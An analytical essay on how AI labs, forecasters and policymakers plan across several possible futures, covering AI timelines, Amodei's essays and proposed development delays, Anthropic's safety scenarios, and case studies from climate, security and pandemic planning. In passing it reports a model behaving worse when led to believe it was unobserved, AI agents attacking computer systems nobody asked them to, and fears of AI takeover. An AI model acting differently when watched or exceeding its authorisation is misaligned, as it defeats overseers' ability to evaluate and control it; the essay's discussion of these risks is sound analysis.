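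The new dates depend on a condition that readers can easily miss. Since August, the team has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so its figures leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow development. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the news site Defense One, appeared nine days after the November update under a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" keeps the uncertainty, but "next year" is the early end of a range.

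*AI 2040*, the team's next major scenario, recommends that the major powers agree to develop superintelligence slowly, over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario because governments choose to delay it. Readers who compare the title with *AI 2027* might make the opposite mistake and think the team had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

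### The case for broad timelines

People who discuss AI often sort themselves into believers in "short" or "long" timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should join neither camp. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of years. Many of those experts also consider a wide range of years plausible, so two people who name different years may hold overlapping views.

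Kokotajlo is a prominent member of the "short" timelines camp, yet the distribution Ord examined peaked in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years.

Ord then divided Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, which put 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in later ones. The next term was the most likely, but Ord thinks acting as if it were certain would clearly be a mistake. This single-scenario fixation would rule out preparing for an earlier arrival and waste the opportunities of a later one.

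Ord warns against two other responses. A minister who hears that the range of dates is wide may pick whichever is convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption because the experts also think it credible that it won't happen. Officials may also wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude measures.

He wants governments to do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field. By 2035, different companies could be in the lead and the balance of power over computer chips could have changed, so plans tailored to today's politics might be useless. A book takes about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance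 that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Work done now may still be worth more than later work because fewer people are doing it now.

### When is it reasonable to concentrate on early AI?

One published reply accepted the wide distribution but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. Its author gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He argued that early arrival is more dangerous and that fewer people are preparing for it, so each person who does can make more of a difference. He also thought it would be easier to plan for, because the world would still resemble today's. He expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines would help less if it comes early.

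An invented example shows how much depends on that last claim. The figures are the value of one more person's work:

| | AI arrives early (35%) | AI arrives late (65%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work aimed at early arrival | 10 | 5 | 6.75 |
| Work aimed at late arrival | 1 | 9 | 6.20 |

Work aimed at early arrival has the higher expected value, although late arrival is nearly twice as likely. Concentrating on the less likely future can therefore be a reasoned choice. If this work transferred less well, and was worth 2 instead of 5 when AI came late, its expected value would fall to 4.8 and the other kind of work would be better. Early arrival would then need a probability of about 44%, up from about 31%, to justify work aimed at it.

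Some work might do harm if AI came late. Another commenter doubted that the downsides would be small, and complained that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. Ord worries that people who warn loudly of imminent change will lose credibility if many years pass without it. Any assessment of late arrival should include these downsides. Late arrival may also offer the greater opportunity for some kinds of work. The reply's author thought the most serious objection to his view was that this might be true of efforts to make a good future better, as opposed to preventing a catastrophe.

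A person fixated on early arrival would compare only 10 with 1. They would make the same choice whether their work was worth 5, 2 or less than nothing if AI came late. An outsider can't identify this fixation just by seeing where someone works, because it depends on whether the values in the late column could change that person's mind.

A choice that is right for one person may be wrong if everyone makes it. If each additional researcher on the same problem adds less than the last, a community should probably divide its effort, even when the next researcher would do best to prepare for early arrival. Ord mainly addresses how the community should divide its work, while the reply mainly addresses what most people should do, so they differ more on the proportions than on whether to prepare for both early and late arrival.

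Changes in forecasts can help test whether someone is fixated on one future. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Someone who weighs the possibilities that AI comes early or late should have become more willing to start long projects after the first change and less willing after the second. They might have good reason not to switch projects, since abandoning a half-finished one is expensive. But if no plausible forecast would have changed their plans, and they have never asked what their work would be worth if AI came late, they are probably fixated.

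## Do the leaders and safety teams of AI companies plan around one future?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its safety researchers plan around one future in that they usually assume advanced AI will arrive soon. They have described many ways it could go well or badly, but they rarely estimate how likely each one is. However, the company also spends money to prevent a danger that may never materialise, and Amodei changed his mind in 2026 about slowing AI development. Someone completely fixed on one future would have had little reason to do either.

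The evidence consists of essays, company statements and an informal puzzle exercise, not controlled experiments. An essay contains only what the writer chose to make public, and findings about Anthropic may not apply to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Within those limits, an outsider can check Anthropic's documents for the five signs of planning for several futures.

### Two essays about the same arrival

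Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what powerful AI could do for the world "if everything goes right". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He guesses that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He says it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but otherwise sets aside the question of timing.

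Amodei presents this as a conditional story, and he is most confident about biology. He calls 20% annual economic growth in poor countries a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace. At the end he imagines all of it happening within a decade, but says he doesn't know whether that world is realistic.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) covers the dangers of AI: systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI to kill on a large scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very rapid change.

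| Sign | *Machines of Loving Grace* | *The Adolescence of Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Describes several futures | One, in which everything goes right | Five kinds of danger, all following fast progress |
| Gives likelihoods | In words, varying by topic | In words, such as a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years |
| Says what to do in each | A few proposals, such as an alliance of democracies | Separate defences against most of the dangers |
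| Spends on more than one | Not discussed | Pays for bioweapon safeguards that may prove unnecessary |
| Names evidence that would change the plan | No | Test results for bioweapons, general terms for the rest |

Both essays define powerful AI in almost the same words. Together they cover the good and bad results of a single event, which is a form of good-versus-bad framing. Amodei acknowledges in the second essay that AI may advance far more slowly than he imagines, but he doesn't describe that future. Slow progress is one of the five scenarios in the British government's set.

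The slow future does influence what Amodei recommends, however, even though the scenarios he describes don't show this on their own. He wants the first laws to require little more than openness about risks and tests, with stricter rules only if evidence of danger grows. This is partly because people who doubt the risks may be right, in which case heavy rules would have been a needless burden. Light rules that can be tightened later are close to a robust option.

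His likelihoods are harder to use. He gives powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. Nobody can check the accuracy of such phrases afterwards, because one reader may take "decent" to mean 20% and another 50%. Even when he gives figures, people simplify them. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he complains that some critics overlooked the range and thought he meant the displacement was already happening.

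The best evidence that Amodei takes more than one future seriously concerns biological weapons. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as AI makes one widely possible, and he admits that the people most likely to want one may lack the patience to carry it out. But in mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might double or triple someone's chance of success in several relevant areas. After this warning sign, the company added programs that detect and block dangerous answers. In some models, these account for nearly 5% of the running cost, money that will have been wasted if nobody ever attempts such an attack.

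### From "untenable" to slowing down

In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room for at most a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

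By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

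This change of mind is evidence against fixation, but it would be stronger if he had said beforehand what would change his mind. He had written only that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The events of the summer fit that description, but so would many others. If he had written that an unprompted attack by AI agents would lead him to support a slowdown, outsiders could have checked whether he kept to it.

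In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That is a plan for a different future, but he names no test result or incident that would trigger it.

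Calling a pause "infeasible" also requires different evidence from calling it "undesirable". The first claim is a forecast about what governments and companies will agree to. The second partly depends on that forecast, because a pause that authoritarian states joined would not let them build AI first. If such an agreement became possible, he would lose one of his three reasons for opposing a pause.

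Amodei may give so few probabilities because he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what people do. That is a reason not to quote a single figure, but a leader could still give one probability for each course of action. To use invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe might be 20% at the present pace, 12% with a year's delay and 4% with a long international slowdown. Readers could then judge whether each delay was worthwhile. Amodei instead writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which leaves open how small, and how much delay that would take.

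In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement would be needed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. His plan has two branches, and he states what would move him from one to the other. A research group with no models to sell can write such a plan more easily than an AI company can.

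Lifland infers part of the disagreement. He notes that Amodei never explicitly says a domestic slowdown would be enough. The third step of Amodei's September plan was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

### What the new delays would do

In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will meanwhile try its own 14-day wait, which he said could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

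Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. If companies observed the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The legal wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he suspects the model slightly underestimates the delay. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions.

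Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood the September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would have been closer. He thinks the only safe course is to stop the car. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will come between the start of self-improvement and the critical level. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

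A small delay could mean that Amodei is nearly certain AI will turn out well, or that he takes a bad outcome seriously but thinks a longer wait by one company would only give the lead to a less careful rival. His proposal of a much longer wait for everyone fits the second explanation better, since someone sure of a good outcome would have little reason to slow the whole industry.

### Commercial incentives and audience

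A company that sells AI may gain from predicting fast progress, which can attract investors, customers and staff. It may also gain from talking about danger, if that makes it look more responsible than its competitors. An article in Quartz described *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a "positioning statement", in which a billionaire asks society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build. Both the hopeful essay and the cautionary one could therefore serve Anthropic's interests, whatever Amodei privately believes.

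Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay (Reuters, cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). We can infer little about motive from one morning's trading, especially for a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before. But the rise suggests that the announcement did not frighten investors, which would make the delays weaker evidence of sacrifice than if the price had fallen.

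In 2024 Amodei explained that he rarely wrote about AI's benefits because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. He also thought he could do more good by discussing risks, since market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway. If so, how often he mentions a future depends on how much he thinks talking about it will help, so counting the hopeful and gloomy passages in his essays would not show how likely he thinks each future is.

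Amodei also chooses words to suit readers who don't share his fears. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei writes of "autonomy" where "AI takeover" would be blunter. Amodei says he wants to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. One critic objected that the word lumps sensational campaigners with people who carefully conclude that the risk is high.

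The objection is a fair criticism of the label but less fair of the essay, in which Amodei answers the pessimists' argument. They reason that a system trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seek it. He replies that AI models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal and instead take on a variety of humanlike personalities from their training. He accepts a weaker version of the worry, that some of the many strange behaviours training produces could be both persistent and destructive.

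A company's spending is harder to tailor to an audience. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discussed whether Anthropic buys too little computing power given Amodei's timelines. If he were certain that powerful AI was a year or two away, he should want to buy nearly all the computing power he could finance. Buying less could mean he is allowing for a later arrival, in which case the bills would come due before the revenue came in. It could also mean that chips were scarce or that lenders were less convinced than he was. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what the company was offered and turned down.

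Commercial motives also don't determine whether a plan covers several futures. A company that blocks bioweapon advice to protect its reputation has still prepared for a future in which someone asks for it.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's safety researchers did not know how hard it would be to build advanced AI that is broadly safe, so the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possibilities into three.

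| Scenario | What is true in it | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, perhaps help policymakers with wider risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe training methods |
| Pessimistic | Safety is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm |

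Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios, but it thought its general picture of rapid AI progress was more likely than not to be right, and admitted that working on AI might have biased it. All three scenarios assume that somebody can build very advanced AI, so, like Amodei's essays, they don't cover a future in which progress stalls.

The names are an example of optimism labelling, and "optimistic" is easy to misread. That scenario is optimistic only about the technical problem. AI systems behave as intended in it, but people may still misuse them, automation could cause widespread harm, and power could shift between countries. A label such as "current methods suffice" would have been clearer.

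Anthropic did plan for more than one scenario, using what it called a "portfolio approach". Some of its researchers developed better training methods, which would matter most if safety turned out to be fairly easy. Others tested whether those methods worked, which would matter more if safety were hard. The company aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios because it thought research would make the most difference there. That can be sensible even if those scenarios are not the most likely, just as it can be sensible to concentrate on AI arriving early without expecting it to. But we can't tell from a list of research areas how many people worked on each.

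### Evidence that cannot separate the scenarios

Anthropic wanted to learn which scenario was real, but it recognised that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A dangerous system could behave well while it was weak, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of which scenario was true.

In this invented example, a researcher starts with the beliefs in the first row, and a model then passes a safety test. A pass is less likely in the intermediate scenario, because the test often reveals fixable faults there.

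| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the test | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of passing | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Belief after a pass | 36% | 40% | 24% |

The overall chance of a pass is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.75. The pessimistic scenario accounts for 0.18 of that, so after a pass its probability rises from 20% to 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = 24%. The researcher is now more confident in both the best and the worst scenarios. Someone who had considered only the optimistic scenario would see the pass simply as confirmation.

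In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already tell during some safety evaluations that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A useful signpost must therefore be much more likely in one scenario than in another. Amodei hopes that examining a model's internal computations will provide such evidence, since a hidden flaw might show up there even if the model behaved perfectly.

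Anthropic's rule in 2023 was to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable precaution against the problem in the table, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be sufficient or what the company should avoid doing in the meantime.

### Can a portfolio include building the most powerful models?

The most serious objection to the portfolio is that it leaves out Anthropic's decision to build some of the most capable AI models in the world. Building them does little harm and brings the benefits sooner in an optimistic scenario, but in a pessimistic one it brings everyone closer to a system that nobody can control. A company can divide its research staff between scenarios, but it can't both train a given model and leave it untrained. On this view, Anthropic has diversified its research but made its biggest decision as if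 the pessimistic scenario were false.

Anthropic gave four reasons for needing frontier models, the most capable of their time:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

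The last reason, that frontier models are useful in the pessimistic scenario too, is meant to answer the objection directly. Anthropic could build one, find that it was dangerous and warn the world. But that requires the danger to become visible before it becomes unmanageable, and Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot".

Anthropic acknowledged the trade-off and said it had trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022, then used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. A company can therefore adjust the timing of a release, and nowadays the length of a training delay, even though it can't half-build a model. Such adjustments give some weight to the pessimistic scenario. How much depends on the size of the adjustments, which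 Häggström and Lifland dispute.

Much also depends on what other companies do. If they would build equally powerful models just as soon anyway, Anthropic's models add little danger and its research may reduce the overall danger. But if its models push rivals to move faster, the danger in the pessimistic scenario grows. In November Amodei acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's safety practices spread because recruits and customers ask other companies for them too.

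Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks acceptable but doesn't argue for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, the position could still be true, just as surgery can help people even though surgeons' careers depend on believing that it does. But Anthropic's dependence on the position would be a reason to ask for evidence from outside the company and to treat the company's own confidence as weak support.

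Anthropic's 2023 plan for the pessimistic scenario also depended on others, because after Anthropic warned of the danger, "the world's institutions" would have to prevent the development of dangerous AI. By early 2026, its chief executive was writing that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. If he was right, the last step of the plan was close to impossible. Strong evidence of danger might make governments more willing to cooperate, and his September proposals moved in that direction. But a company that relies on that hope should say what it will do if it gives the warning and nobody else stops.

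### Nine wrong predictions

Individual safety researchers can fall into a similar habit, as Raymond Arnold found when he ran an exercise for a planning workshop. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Arnold, 2024) describes sessions in which three fairly young AI alignment researchers each played the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn its rules by moving things around, but Arnold asked the researchers to write a complete plan before touching anything and to give a probability for each step.

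Each of the three looked at a hard level and decided that it seemed impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They then put the chance of that assumption at about 70%. The plan failed, so they found another doubtful assumption and gave it about 70% as well, and then did so a third time. One of them went down to 60% on a later attempt. All nine predictions were wrong. If the stated probabilities had been correct at each attempt, and the three players' results were independent, this would happen only about once in 38,000 times:

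0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026

Arnold was struck that participants said aloud that they would not normally find the assumption likely, and then gave it 70%. His girlfriend repeated the exercise with other young people and got similar results. He later tried it with a mixed group that included more experienced people in AI safety, several of them fairly pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had given an appropriately low probability. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were.

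Even so, three people are too few to show how common the habit is among alignment researchers. Arnold ran the sessions himself, had no comparison group, and didn't know whether the first three had ever practised giving probabilities. The later group differed in both experience and outlook, so we can't attribute its better results to pessimism. Arnold also points out that puzzles are more deliberately misleading than most real problems, so people whose probabilities are accurate for ordinary problems will look overconfident on puzzles.

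Puzzles differ from research in another way that partly excuses the participants. A designer has made sure that every level has a solution. Suppose an assumption starts with a 20% chance of being true, and would make the level solvable if it were. Suppose there is also a 25% chance, if it is false, that the level has some other solution the player hasn't thought of. Knowing that the level can be solved raises the probability of the assumption:

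0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 50%

So it is reasonable for a player to become more confident in an assumption when every alternative seems impossible. But to reach 70% from the same starting point, the player would have to put the chance of another solution at only about 11%. On this reading, the participants' mistake was being too sure they had thought of everything. A researcher trying to make superintelligent AI safe has even less justification for this reasoning, because nobody has guaranteed that the problem has a solution, and without that guarantee the probability of the assumption stays at 20%.

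### "If this is false, we are doomed"

Arnold relates the exercise to a frequent complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky says people propose plans that depend on a questionable assumption and, when challenged, answer that everyone is doomed if it's false, so they might as well assume it's true. Worse, in his view, some persuade themselves that the assumption was never questionable.

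Part of the first answer is sound. If every available plan would do equally badly when the assumption is false, the best plan is whichever does best when it is true, even if that is very unlikely. People can therefore have good reason to plan around an assumption they don't believe.

The reasoning fails when another plan would do better if the assumption were false. Suppose a safety team can either develop a method that works well only if future AI systems resemble today's, or work on ways to delay dangerous systems. The invented figures below are the chances of avoiding a catastrophe.

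| | Assumption true | Assumption false | Overall, if 20% likely | Overall, if 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the method | 50% | 2% | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Work on delay | 20% | 15% | 16.0% | 18.5% |

At 20%, working on delay is the better choice. A team that let its estimate drift up to 70%, as Arnold's participants did, would develop the method instead. The two plans are equally good when the assumption is about 30% likely, so a rough estimate is enough if it is honest. If both entries in the "false" column were zero, developing the method would be better at any probability. Calling the situation "doomed" if the assumption is false therefore implies that every other plan would fail too, and the team should check that before relying on it.

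The probability of success also matters after a team has chosen its plan. It affects how hard the team should look for a third plan and what it should tell people who depend on its work. A 10% chance of success may justify carrying on if nothing better is available, but it would not justify reassuring a government. The danger grows with each convenient assumption a plan adds, as it does with each step in a long forecast.

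Anthropic's strategy contains a similar step. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, which leaves careful development as the main hope, and he also believes careful development can succeed. If a pause is infeasible, that is a reason to work on careful development, but it isn't evidence that careful development can succeed. It also doesn't make careful development the only thing worth working on, because if its chances are poor, even an unlikely international agreement could be worth a good deal of effort.

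## Do policymakers plan around one future?

Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario depends on governments acting on a warning, so it matters how officials handle several possible futures. Policymakers usually give more than one outcome a realistic chance when researchers ask them for probabilities. But climate negotiators responded weakly to new evidence, and national security officials were far too sure of their judgments. There is less evidence about what officials plan for. In one well-documented failure, Britain's pandemic preparations relied too heavily on influenza. When a British department used the government's five scenarios to plan for AI, it set aside the two in which progress slows.

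### How climate negotiators used a forecast

In 2015, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at COP21, the United Nations climate conference in Paris (*COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, 2017). About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The researchers asked each policymaker to assume that countries would make the emissions cuts they had pledged, and then to give the probability of each of four outcomes for warming by 2100: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C.

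The policymakers surveyed did not treat any one outcome as certain. They thought warming of 2–3°C was most likely, followed closely by 3–4°C. Their median probability for warming below 2°C was 8%, although the Paris conference went on to adopt a goal of "well below 2°C". The two may be consistent, because the question concerned existing pledges, which governments could still strengthen. Even this group had trouble stating a whole distribution. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest.

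Delegates from vulnerable countries and emerging economies put the chance of warming above 4°C roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher than delegates from richer countries did. A bleak forecast could strengthen their case in the negotiations. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the difference, because they had no reason to hope for that much warming.

The researchers then showed everyone a path on which global emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, with the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. They randomly assigned each person one of three charts:

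- a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the average
- the same box, plus a dot for each model that fell outside it
- the same box, plus a dot for every model

The policymakers gave their four probabilities again, this time taking the emissions path as given. About 19% adopted the models' projections almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% changed none of their answers. The researchers measured the gap between two sets of probabilities by squaring the difference in each temperature range, adding the squares and taking the square root. The average gap between the policymakers and the models shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.41 before the policymakers saw the chart to 0.32 afterwards.

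In May 2016 the team repeated the experiment with business students who had spent months preparing for a simulated climate negotiation. (The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its methods section and tables.) The students started with beliefs much like the policymakers' but moved closer to the models' projections, and 25% adopted them almost exactly.

Showing policymakers a dot for every model, rather than the plain box, made their answer for any given temperature range 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to move closer to the projections, depending on the analysis. Dots for the outlying models alone made no difference. But the full set of dots did not help with the range above 4°C, and it did not significantly reduce the overall gap between the policymakers' answers and the projections.

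Chart type had no detectable effect on the students, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment. Students who saw the plain box were already about 20 points more likely than policymakers to move closer to the models, so they may have had less to gain. Policymakers rated the chart with every model slightly more informative than the plain box, but no more credible. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant in most of the analyses, so part of it may be chance.

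Bosetti and colleagues suggest three reasons why the policymakers changed their answers so little. They were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators, who changed their answers less than other policymakers did, may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some people may also have doubted that emissions would follow the stated path, and based their answers on the path they expected instead.

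The researchers think anyone without special knowledge of the models should have adopted the projections. That standard is a little too strict, because 30 models can share an error, and a careful person might give extreme warming a higher probability than the spread of their projections implies.

Clinging to earlier probabilities is related to fixating on a single scenario, but not the same. Someone can give all four outcomes a realistic chance, refuse to revise those chances, and still prepare for every one. The experiment did not ask anyone to make a plan. But slow revision makes signposts less useful, because an official who barely reacts to evidence may need several warnings before changing course.

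### Overconfidence among security officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials attending four military education programmes. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

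Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32% were false.

Friedman scored the answers by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The cost of too much certainty is clear from the statements they rated at 90%, of which 57% were true:

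0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354

If they had said 57% instead, they would have scored better with no extra knowledge:

0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² = 0.245

The statements the officials rated as likelier were more often true, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. When 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys, they were about as overconfident. Results about confidence from students and online volunteers may therefore apply to officials better than one might expect.

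Another of the survey's findings comes closer to showing fixation. For some questions, Friedman randomly gave half the officials one version and half its opposite. Some estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement they are given is true than why it is false.

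Organisations sometimes build their analysis around one possibility. In 2002, American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman advises against such "single-outcome forecasting" and recommends judging several explanations together. He also says that senior members of George W. Bush's administration did little systematic work on the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

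A short warning improved the officials' judgment. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This group's average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. But 0.274 is worse than the score from answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

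The surveys measured quick judgments, mostly about present facts, and official analysis may be more careful. The officials were even more overconfident about future events, though those questions may have been harder. In an earlier study that Friedman cites, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Those analysts wrote forecasts as part of their job and had more time to think. Institutions can apparently correct for overconfidence, and sometimes overcorrect.

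### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

British pandemic planning shows that an institution can describe more than one future and still prepare for only one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The British government's risk assessments described each type of emergency through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to be challenging but plausible. There were two for infectious disease. In the 2019 assessment, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people in Britain, and an outbreak of some other new disease would kill 200. Neither scenario covered a disease like Covid-19, which was new and not influenza but spread just as widely. Official figures put the deaths involving Covid-19 at more than 225,000 by June 2023.

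Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Martin Hibberd, who works on emerging diseases, explains in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry* that countries could contain SARS because most people showed symptoms before they passed it on. The expert committee that advised the health department had called an outbreak on that scale likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The department adopted the smaller scenario anyway. As a result, officials gave too little thought to what a larger outbreak would require, such as a national system for testing and contact tracing.

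Reviewers had warned about this use of scenarios long before. In 2010, after a mild influenza pandemic, Deirdre Hine reported that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The statistician David Spiegelhalter notes that another government review that year criticised focusing too much on a single scenario.

In the influenza scenario, planners also assumed that very large numbers of people would inevitably fall ill. They concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist, therefore thinks the plans were as unfit for influenza as for other viruses. If he is right, preparing for the correct virus would not have been enough, because the planners had also settled on one course of events.

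### Was the failure avoidable?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her unit aimed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. She said it did not realistically have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

Her objection resembles Manski's limited defence of shortcuts, that analysing every future can take more effort than it is worth. But adding one more scenario, a pandemic caused by a new respiratory virus, would have been a much smaller job for the unit, and would have tested whether the general capabilities could adapt. Several departments said that Covid-19 was too unlikely to foresee. Hallett rejected this because two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared in the previous 20 years.

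Some scientists disagree with her account. The statistician Thomas House, who served on a modelling group that advised the government, says the claim that Britain prepared for influenza instead of Covid "makes little sense" to him. He argues that planners never intended to treat every influenza pandemic as mild or every coronavirus like SARS. American officials had considered large-scale restrictions years earlier and shelved them, and there were serious doubts about whether they would work and how much harm they would do. On this view, the lack of a plan for lockdown was partly a considered judgment.

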